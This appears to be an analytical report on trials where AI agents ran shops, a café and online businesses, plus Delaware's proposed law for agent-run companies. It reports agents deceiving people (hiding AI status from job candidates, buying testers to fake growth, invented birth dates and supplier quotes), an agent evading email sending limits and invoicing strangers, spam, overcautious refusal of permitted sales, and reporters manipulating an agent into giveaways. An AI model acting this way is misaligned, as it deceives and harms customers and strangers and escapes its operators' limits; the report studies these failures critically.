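The new set-up also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash that acted as the shop's chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Seymour Cash demanded to approve all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50 percent. The same message gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, with $2,649.20 earned so far and $12,287.25 to go. The correct remainder is $12,350.80. The mistake did no harm,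 but it is a poor sign in an agent meant to impose financial discipline.

After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many.

Whether this saved money depends on how common each kind of concession was beforehand. The next table applies the same proportions to a hypothetical shop where every item is priced at $15 and discounts are 20 percent.

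| Concession | Number before | Revenue given up | Number after | Revenue given up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Discounts | 50 | $150 | 10 | $30 |
| Free items | 4 | $60 | 2 | $30 |
| Refunds | 5 | $75 | 15 | $225 |
| Store credits | 5 | $75 | 10 | $150 |
| **Total** | | **$360** | | **$435** |

This shop gives up $75 more than before, even though discounts have nearly disappeared. If it had started with 100 discounts instead of 50, the new CEO would have saved it $45. Anthropic reports only proportions for its own shop, but suspects that the business started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

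Seymour Cash was a weak check on Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. Suppose Claudius makes a certain mistake in 30 percent of cases and a reviewer misses it 30 percent of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, only 9 percent of cases go wrong. But if the reviewer always misses the mistake because it has the same weakness, 30 percent go wrong, the same as with no review.

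An employee proposed a contract to lock in the price of a large onion purchase in January. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

The two agents also sometimes talked through the night, drifting from sales into messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic gave them stricter instructions. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

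### What Anthropic credited for the improvement

According to Anthropic, one of the most helpful changes was a simple requirement that Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because Claudius lost money on the cubes in phase one by quoting prices without research.

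A third agent, Clothius, also helped by taking over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, so Claudius could focus on food and drink. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, though that became much easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

The customers also changed, as Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals. The newer models, the tools, the procedure and the calmer customers overlapped, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the shop's improvement. Anthropic could easily have measured Seymour Cash's effect by removing it in alternate weeks. It could also have replaced its rule on margins with software that rejects any price below cost, regardless of what a customer says.

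People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, a restriction meant to ensure that a person checked every purchase before it went ahead.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

As Anthropic's employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, the company handed it to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who tried the set-ups from both phases. Its job was again to order stock, set prices and make a profit, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. By the end it had given away all its stock and gone bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

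The reporters were trying to break the agent, so their success does not show how often ordinary customers would cheat it. But a shop can lose far more on one bad decision than it earns on a good one. If each snack brings in $1 of profit, giving away a $500 games console wipes out the profit from 500 snacks. So an agent could handle more than 99 percent of its conversations sensibly and still lose money, especially once customers tell one another which stories fool it.

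### A boutique with a three-year lease

Running Andon Labs' next shop took far more decisions than running a fridge. The company signed a three-year lease on a space in San Francisco's upscale Cow Hollow district and, in its own words quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it". Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could spend up to $100,000 to create and stock the shop. Luna's only other instruction was to make a profit.

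Luna chose to sell books, prints, candles, games and branded goods. It set the prices, designed the logo, picked the music and had a mural painted. It advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired staff. It did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that knowing would put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. It paid one employee $24 an hour and two others $22, and attributed the difference to experience.

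Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares Luna's role to a chief executive's. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the title of "de facto CEO" but added that it had a board of advisers at Andon Labs. People at the company signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna struggled with. Andon Labs also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

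The staff receive deliveries, fill the shelves and greet visitors. Customers pay by picking up an old-fashioned telephone and telling Luna what they are buying, which can be slower than paying a person. When a reporter from the local news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

One clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI keeping a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignored its requests to go to the back room because that would leave the shop unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

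Luna was worse at identifying problems with staff. It failed to schedule anyone for the shop's second day, Moneywise reports. In August it moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that the staff handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory.

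*AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave several warnings and then recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. News reports nonetheless described this as the first time an AI manager had fired someone. The delay matters more than who made the final decision. A human manager who had written the policy would probably have acted long before the seventeenth late arrival.

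### How much the boutique has lost

In its first two weeks, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. By mid-September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model.

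A $40,000 fall over five months averages $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last until about spring 2027, two years before the lease ends. The shop's real losses are probably larger, though. One clerk working eight hours a day at $22 an hour costs $176 a day, or about $27,000 over five months. That would leave only $13,000 for rent, decoration and stock in an expensive district, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the shop's bills from outside Luna's budget.

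Reports from August and September say that Luna runs on Claude but do not give a version. A newer model may already have replaced Sonnet 4.6, so the losses cannot be attributed to Sonnet 4.6 alone.

SFGate's reporter objected that Andon Labs had not set up the experiment to produce proper results. The criticism is fair because there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and many boutiques run by people lose money in their first months. Results from more businesses would help. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the software it uses for these experiments, so that other companies can have agents run their businesses.

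### A café in Stockholm

The café opened on 18 April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, and business started well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona read the lease and drew up a list of urgent tasks from it, including a food registration and a $13,000 deposit. Mona rejected applicants with too little specialty coffee experience and hired two baristas. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

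The café took in just over $4,000 in its first 14 days. If that figure includes the two deals, they made up almost a third of it. They were good deals, but the café still had to make the 300 coffees it had sold in advance for about $3.17 each.

Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas warned that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoiled tomatoes, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Particle's *AI Agent Put in Charge of Stockholm Café Struggles* reports that Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and missed the bakery's deadlines so often that the staff took sandwiches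 off the menu on some days.

In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. It had therefore spent roughly $22,000 of its budget and sales revenue combined, much of it on one-time costs. If the $13,000 deposit came from the same budget, it accounts for more than half of that spending, and landlords normally return deposits, so the bank balance in May was weak evidence about whether the café could make money from coffee.

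*Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026) reports that 50 to 80 people came each day in the first weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Ten customers spending $8 each would bring in $80, but a barista paid $18 an hour for eight hours would cost $144. Even perfect ordering of supplies could not make up that difference, and the café would also have to pay for rent, coffee and the model.

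The most likely reason for the fall is that people came once out of curiosity and did not return. On the boutique's thirteenth day, Luna wrote in a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality had to bring them back. Five months later, SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny afternoon and found no other customers.

### Failures the simulation had predicted

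The first vending simulation had already produced several of these mistakes. One agent kept ordering goods it did not need, as Luna later did with candles and Mona with gloves. Simulated agents misjudged delivery times, much as Mona later missed bakery deadlines. Claudius's emails to security resemble a simulated agent's report to the FBI.

That version could not have predicted the discounts, because it simulated customers with a formula and they could not haggle. In Vending-Bench 2, some later Claude models made the opposite mistake and refused refunds they owed. These were different models, and their incentives also differed. The simulation scores an agent only on its final balance, whereas Claudius dealt every day with colleagues who wanted favours. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. An owner therefore could not have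 told from the simulation whether a model would be too generous or too stingy.

Under the formula, customers also come to the machine every day. A poor choice of products reduces sales, but the agent never has to attract visitors. Attracting them was probably the biggest problem for both the boutique and the café.

The simulation also doesn't test how an agent treats its staff, since the simulated helper is never late and has no legal rights. In the office shop, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay it offered was $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

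Memory also seems to matter more in a real shop than in the first simulation. Luna's missing handbook delayed its response to the late worker. A vending agent uses its prices and stock levels all the time, but a shop manager may not need the attendance policy for weeks and may have lost it by then.

The real shops were easier than the simulations in one respect, because people were there to correct the agents' mistakes. A colleague stopped an agent from signing an illegal contract, and a barista told an agent that the eggs would explode. Andon Labs could measure how much this help is worth by recording every correction, the time it took and the loss it prevented, then charging the shop for that time.

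## Online businesses run with real money

The boutique and the café had staff who could catch an agent's mistakes. Andon Labs' next trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), removed most of that help. It came out on 5 December 2026 and had three of the newest models each think up five businesses, build the websites and find customers online. All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing ranked first because it spent the least. In September, a company called Bottleneck Labs had published a looser trial that gave seven models $300 and a computer each. They earned nothing, and two billed strangers a total of $12,431.

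### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The three models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and a way to take card payments. The agents ran on Andon Labs' Pion software and could start other agents to help them. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November.

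The agents could not approach strangers to make sales. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. The last two rules limited what they could sell, because a chatbot will write a poem or a business letter for free and most physical goods take longer than a day to make and ship. Several of the businesses therefore sold urgent or personalised work, such as translations and funeral programmes.

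| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | Five untouched accounts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 | $0 |
| Spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 | $0 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 | $0 |
| **Average loss per business** | **$89** | **$203** | **$256** | **$0** |

The spending row is revenue plus the loss and excludes the cost of running the models. Together the businesses took in $825.91 and lost $2,742.

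Fable earned most of its revenue from two mundane but useful products. Four energy-code reports for builders who needed permits brought in $316, and two orders for funeral programmes brought in $338. Its other five sales, four of them from a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up, added about $44. The funeral business had the highest revenue of all 15 businesses but also the biggest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $841.

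### Why selling nothing won

Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also said Astra reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data.

Astra's conclusion was correct for these 77 hours. An untouched account would have kept its $1,000 and beaten every business in the test, including Astra's best, which lost $18. But Astra did not act on its conclusion consistently. One of its businesses, Gathered Portrait, lost $254, more than the other four combined.

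Astra also turned down income. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it sent paying customers away, and it rejected a Santa actor who was available in time. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test whose rules allowed none. Much of the work stopped as a result, though an owner might be glad of an agent that asks before signing things.

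Astra's lead over Fable is unlikely to be due to chance, since four of Astra's five businesses lost less than any of Fable's. But Astra spent about a quarter as much as Fable, and with so few sales across all the businesses, the ranking mostly shows which models spent the least.

The share of visitors who buy is a better measure of selling. Faisal reports that every sale came through Google Ads and that Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same adverts would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra orders had been the same average size and cost nothing to fulfil, Fable would easily have come first, with revenue of about $1,640, but would still have had an average loss of about $14.

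The 4 percent figure may be too high a standard. A website that is two days old has no reviews and no returning customers, so a person starting from nothing would probably fall short of it too. Andon Labs could test this by giving a few experienced online sellers the same $1,000, the same rules and the same 77 hours.

### What three days can show about a new firm

New firms usually lose money at first, and a short test includes the early costs but not the later income. Suppose two firms each lose $250 in their first three days on websites and trial adverts. After that, one makes $10 a day, while the other loses $10 a day because it keeps spending more on adverts than it earns from sales.

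| Total gain or loss | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm that finds a working advert | −$250 | $20 | $320 |
| Firm that never does | −$250 | −$520 | −$820 |
| Firm that does nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On day 3, the first two firms have identical accounts, and the idle firm is ahead of both. MMM-Bench stopped at about that point. GPT-5.5's best run in the Princeton start-up would also have looked like a failure in its first month.

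The cost of each additional sale would show which of these businesses could become profitable, but profit after three days does not. Fable's energy-code business received an average of $79 per report and spent about $112 for each one sold. If most of that spending went on building the site and testing adverts, the business might have become profitable within weeks, but if most of it went on paying for clicks, selling more reports would have increased the loss. Daily advertising and sales figures would show which was the case, as would keeping the 15 websites open for another two months.

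The businesses also opened on Cyber Monday, when retailers advertise heavily, so clicks may have cost more than usual. Demand for anything involving Santa disappears after Christmas, and some costs arrive late because customers can ask for a refund or dispute a card payment long after the third day.

Three days is long enough to see whether an agent can open a business, and the results on that measure are better than the losses suggest. Fable started with an empty bank account page and received paid orders in several unrelated trades.

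Andon Labs concludes that models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The evidence supports the first claim well for businesses this young, but "getting close" is more of a guess. Fable lost about $1.45 for every dollar it took in, and Andon Labs has some interest in the answer because it wants other companies to run on Pion.

### An instruction to spend everything

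In the summer of 2026, Bottleneck Labs ran two trials that gave the agents far more freedom. Its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the first, in which an agent called Saul took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The app, GutCheck, is a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul had $350, an unlocked computer and unlimited use of the model.

The published prompt is a single line about growing the business. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives the full instruction, which was much harsher. Saul was told that the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and that any money left in the bank at the end would count for nothing.

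Saul began sensibly by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions, and it made some useful changes to the code. It then tried to advertise, but it could not get its posts through on Reddit or Product Hunt, or log in properly to Apple's and Meta's advertising systems. With time running out, it paid $99.50 for a campaign of 50 testers to increase the user count. It set up the campaign to give testers a reason to buy the app, so in effect it was paying people to become customers. It also sent a lot of email to people who had tested earlier versions, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free.

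The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Buying testers to show growth was dishonest, but it was also predictable, because the instruction made saving pointless and demanded more users by the next day. In MMM-Bench, every unspent dollar counted towards the score, and another OpenAI model spent almost nothing. The two models are from different generations, so the scoring cannot explain the whole difference. Rerunning MMM-Bench with leftover money worth nothing would show how much of Astra's caution was a response to the rules.

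### Seven agents and no customers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second trial. Each agent had $300, an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, a bank account and a Stripe account for taking payments, but this time no existing product. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now", and the agents had 72 hours.

The models made a total of 27,053 tool calls and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their paid adverts appeared 76 times. Their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The seven accounts began with a combined $2,100 and ended with $1,740.20, an average loss of about $51 per account.

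That is a smaller loss than Astra's $89. By bank balance alone, these agents did better than the winner of MMM-Bench, but that doesn't make them better managers. They had less money to lose, and they struggled to spend it on anything that would bring in customers.

Most of the agents also chose to sleep for more than half of the trial, and Muse, Meta's model, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Waiting can be reasonable when a seller has sent offers and needs replies. It makes less sense when a business has no visitors and only three days to operate, since nothing will change while the agent sleeps.

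The active agents did more damage. An agent called Quinn, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, set up a service that checked the quality of public software projects. It sent the projects' owners free reports to try to sell them more detailed ones. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription from another provider and sent 113 more messages before that company blocked it too. Quinn then switched to Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers, and sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599, to people who had ordered nothing.

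Quinn considered whether this was too aggressive, but decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. Grok used the same trick after its own email ran out and brought in another $81.

Grok's main business was rewriting job applications. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and emailed them repeatedly. One recipient started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting these messages, which were arriving about three times a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned of the complaints and cancelled all the invoices.

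The $12,431 in Bottleneck Labs' headline is the amount the agents asked for, and nobody paid it. The company designed, ran and wrote up the trial itself, and a dramatic failure brings attention to a small business. But it has released full records of what each agent did, so outsiders can check its account.

### The model's own bill

Running the seven agents cost about $2,800 in fees to model providers, almost eight times the $360 the agents spent on their businesses.

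A headline figure may or may not include the cost of running the model. Saul's balance fell by $99.50 in the first trial, but Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447. The other $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model for a day. MMM-Bench's scores exclude this cost, and Faisal notes that Andon Labs did not publish it.

Bottleneck Labs paid about $400 per agent for 72 hours in its second trial, although most of the agents slept for much of the time. If each MMM-Bench business also spent $400 on its model, a rough estimate puts the average losses at $489 for Astra, $603 for Fable and $656 for Neon, and the total loss would rise from $2,742 to about $8,700. Fable's energy-code business would not have covered its model's bill even if its website and adverts had been free.

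The models' ranking could also change. Astra finished about $113 ahead of Fable per business, so Fable would overtake it if Astra's bill per business were more than $113 higher than Fable's. A gap of that size is quite possible, since a year with GPT-6 Astra in the vending simulation cost about $700 more than a year with GPT-6 Sol.

The model's bill is more like a wage than a materials cost, because an agent that reads its inbox every few minutes costs money even on days when nobody buys. At $400 for three days, the bill comes to $4,000 a month, and a website would have to sell about 51 energy-code reports a month just to cover it. The same bill would be only 4% of sales for a firm that sells $100,000 a month, but these trials put models in charge of the kind of company least able to afford it.

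None of the agents had a reason to economise on model use, because the people running the trials paid for it separately. Charging it to the business would be more realistic, and would give an agent a reason to pause when there was no work or to hand simple jobs to a cheaper model.

Needing money to keep running could also make agents more desperate. On iLands, a platform for AI agents, the agents must buy the tokens they run on. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes about six messages in two days from such agents, all offering to do the writer's research. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for payment.

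### Costs that fall on strangers

Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing. If each email took its recipient 20 seconds to open and delete, the agents used up more than 15 hours of other people's time, which profit figures don't count. Worse, the invoices could have increased Quinn's profit. They averaged $247, so if one recipient had carelessly paid, Quinn would probably have been the only agent in either company's trials to finish with more money than it started with.

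MMM-Bench bans models from approaching strangers, and the accounts of the test mention no spam. The ban may not be the only reason, because the models were also newer and had working adverts as an alternative. Bottleneck Labs could separate these explanations by repeating its trial with one added sentence forbidding unsolicited email. The first version of its trial showed that sending limits are a poor substitute for such a rule, because Quinn treated each limit as a delivery problem and looked for another route.

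Other kinds of dishonesty continued under the stricter rules. Neon twice entered invented birth dates in sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon's dishonesty let it complete more tasks without human help, so a test that measured only independence would have ranked its conduct above Fable's. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026), which covers Andon Labs' projects, including radio stations run by agents, lists lying and collusion among the problems Andon Labs has encountered.

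Andon Labs set its limits before the businesses opened, while Bottleneck Labs stepped in after strangers complained. Waiting to intervene shows more of what a model does when nothing stops it, but the people who received Quinn's invoices had not agreed to take part. Bottleneck Labs could have seen the same behaviour by giving Quinn a payment system that only appeared to send invoices.

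## What a chief executive does that the tests leave out

The agents in the online trials set prices, wrote adverts and sent invoices. People at Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs chose the goals and deadlines, and people handled the complaints. Much of a chief executive's job consists of choosing goals, appointing and dismissing senior staff, settling disputes, dealing with the board, investors and regulators, and answering for the result. No test covers all of this work. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, still requires directors to be human. At the firms that claim to have an AI chief executive, people still make the major decisions.

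### The job and the tests

Chief executives spend most of their time with other people. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tracked 27 of them for three months each and found that they spent 72 percent of their working time in meetings. A model in a simulation mostly reads figures and enters decisions, though some models also negotiate by message. The next table lists the main parts of the job and the tests that come closest to them.

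| Part of the job | Closest that a test comes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Models in MMM-Bench thought up their own businesses | Andon Labs had already set the goal of profit within 77 hours |
| Changing the product | GPT-4o designed cars from a set of parts | Ideas that the simulator does not list |
| Appointing and dismissing people | Chatbots running the simulated retailer decided on hiring | Choosing between candidates and leading them afterwards |
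| Settling conflicts | Four managers gave a model conflicting advice | Managers who argue back or hide information |
| Boards and investors | Investors in EnterpriseArena accept or refuse by formula | Persuading them and negotiating terms |
| Regulators | *Business Arena* fines shops that sell without a certificate | Inspections, lawsuits and unclear rules |
| Answering for the result | None | A manager with something to lose |

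Chen and colleagues write that their agent faces "the same challenges as a human CEO", but they list what they left out. They found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing a product, so NovaMind's product is just a quality score. An agent can pay to raise the score from 70 to 80, but it can't replace a writing assistant with a tool for accountants. To keep each run affordable, they also left out compliance, security and fundraising. None of the agent's 34 tools lets it hire or dismiss anyone, and it has no board to report to.

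Some of these omissions make the test easier, since NovaMind cannot suffer a data leak or a regulator's fine. Others make it harder. A real founder can ask investors for more money, so a model that went bankrupt at NovaMind might have survived with one round of funding.

Choosing goals is the hardest part to test, because researchers cannot score a decision until they have set one. Suppose a chief executive has to decide whether to close a factory that makes a small profit and employs 400 people. The right answer depends on how much the owners care about profit, the town and the company's reputation. A simulator can mark the decision right or wrong only if its designer has already decided how much each of these matters.

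Trials in real shops cover more of the work with people than simulations do, since Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco boutique, hired and managed its staff.

### Who may legally hold the post

Delaware's rules matter far beyond the state because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there, according to the journalist Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, which means a human being, not a company or program. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director.

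A chief executive, however, is an officer and need not be a director. Delaware leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws or the board, and its section on officers, unlike Nevada's law, does not require them to be human. It is still unclear whether Delaware would allow a model to be an officer, because the same section covers an officer's death and resignation, and the lawmakers who wrote it surely had people in mind. A company that gave a model the title would take a legal risk for little benefit, since it can give the model most of the work without the title.

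The board must either manage the company or direct the people who do. Directors could therefore let a model set prices and order stock, as long as they stayed in charge of it. They could not put it on a board committee, because only directors can sit on one. Even a committee of directors cannot change the bylaws or recommend a merger to stockholders when it needs their vote. In October 2025 Logitech's chief executive, Hanneke Faber, called for AI agents in every board meeting, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). An agent that only gave advice would fit within these limits.

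Relying on that advice could still cause legal problems for directors. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but it does not mention software. Directors who approved a disastrous purchase on a model's recommendation might be better protected if a human finance chief had checked the figures and signed the report.

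A court cannot imprison a program or collect damages from it. Today, if an agent cheats a customer, the customer has to pursue the company that used it or the people responsible. It may be hard to prove intent when nobody told the agent to lie.

### Delaware's plan for companies run by agents

Delaware may change some of this. In July 2025 its legislature assigned the state's AI Commission to draft a law to test agents in corporate governance (Delaware News, 2025). The June 2026 draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature, and TechSpot expects that to happen next year.

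The programme would run for 30 months, and a committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would choose the participants. Each AIC would have one owner, who must be able to shut the agent down. The agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it does and tell customers and suppliers beforehand that the company is a temporary test. If the company loses its agent, the owner must run the business personally and appoint another agent within 30 days.

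To deal with the problem of intent, the draft would have courts presume that an agent meant to do whatever it did, and meant any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. Courts would also presume that the agent and its company know every fact the agent can work out from its training, which is a demanding standard for a model trained on much of the internet. The two agents in Anthropic's office shop overlooked the ban on onion futures, but they would probably have counted as knowing about it.

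How much the owner would have to pay is less clear. An owner would not be liable for the agent's actions if the company had enough capital at the time, unless the owner used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let it stray outside its stated purpose. Enough capital means, among other things, that

$$\text{assets} > \text{liabilities} + M \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{cash} \ge M$$

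where $M$ is a minimum set by the Secretary of State. Suppose $M$ is $50,000, and a company has $200,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and $120,000 in liabilities. It passes both tests. Then the agent makes a serious mistake, and a court awards a customer $500,000.

Under the liability shield, the customer can claim only against the company, whose $200,000 must also cover its other debts. But another section of the draft requires the owner to add money whenever the company lacks enough capital, and lets creditors enforce this. Liabilities are now $620,000, so the owner would have to add more than $470,000. Read literally, the two sections lead to very different outcomes, and lawmakers would need to settle which one applies.

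It is also unclear whether the exception for fraud would apply to an owner whose agent committed it. If an AIC's agent invented supplier quotes, as Claude Opus 5 did in the vending simulation, the company would be liable, but its owner could argue that they never used the company for fraud. The owner could also have withdrawn the profits every month, as long as the company kept the minimum capital. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified. In October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

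Supporters reply that agents will run businesses whether or not the law provides for them. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a legal identity gives injured people somebody to sue, and that without one the businesses will move offshore. This is a good argument for registration, capital requirements and an off switch, but a weaker one for protecting owners, since a state could require those safeguards without protecting owners. Both authors have an interest in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and the state earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework.

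Such companies could provide better evidence than any trial so far, because they would trade for up to two years with real customers and legal liability. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the records the companies submit to the state would be exempt from public disclosure, so the public might never see the accounts behind it. Delaware could release each company's accounts under a pseudonym, which would protect business secrets and still show whether the agents made money.

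### Firms that claim an AI chief executive

Several firms have already given software the title of chief executive. In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, made a virtual executive called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The rum maker Dictador gave the title to a robot called Mika. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), both helped with decisions, but people still made the major ones.

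HeyBoss, whose customers use teams of AI "executives" to build websites, appointed an avatar as its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reports that the avatar assisted in negotiations for $3.5 million of funding, which could mean anything from drafting replies to proposing terms. The appointment is also useful publicity for a company that sells AI executives.

In November 2026, Skyfall AI introduced Steve as "the world's first AI CEO", although Tang Yu had been given the title four years earlier. In July, Skyfall had planned for people to keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. By November, a human owner was also setting Steve's goals and making the most important business decisions.

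Steve's software checks each proposed action against the owner's rules, then carries it out, carries it out and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner might, for example, let Steve refund up to $30 without asking. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent, but it makes the word "autonomously" hard to interpret. If Steve took 10,000 small actions in a month and the owner made five large decisions about prices and products, Steve would have taken 99.95 percent of the actions, but the owner would still be running the company. Skyfall could clear this up by publishing how many decisions fell into each category and how much money they involved.

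The results are early and come from Skyfall itself. Stanciuc reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7 percent at one business and was still 3 percent below its level at purchase at another, and that the third was too new to judge. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but said only that it had been running the first two businesses on Steve for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

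Revenue can also grow without profit. A business whose monthly revenue rises from $5,000 to $11,385 has grown by 127.7 percent, but it is worse off if it spent an extra $8,000 a month on advertising to achieve that. Skyfall's announcement gave no profit figures, and its public dashboards were to hide each business's name, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

The second business could be the better achievement, because Skyfall says its revenue had been falling for five years and has now stabilised. Whether it is depends on how fast revenue was falling. At 15 percent a year, revenue would drop by only about 3 percent in two and a half months without a change of manager.

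Steve's businesses also involve little of the work that the simulations leave out. Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners or a handful of workers, and planned to give any workers a "generous departure package", according to a report that Stanciuc cites. The one conflict Skyfall describes was between two software agents, which kept handing each other a website update because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make it. Steve solved this by having a coordinating agent step in, but it is harder to satisfy two human managers who want the same budget.

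### The case for putting a model in charge

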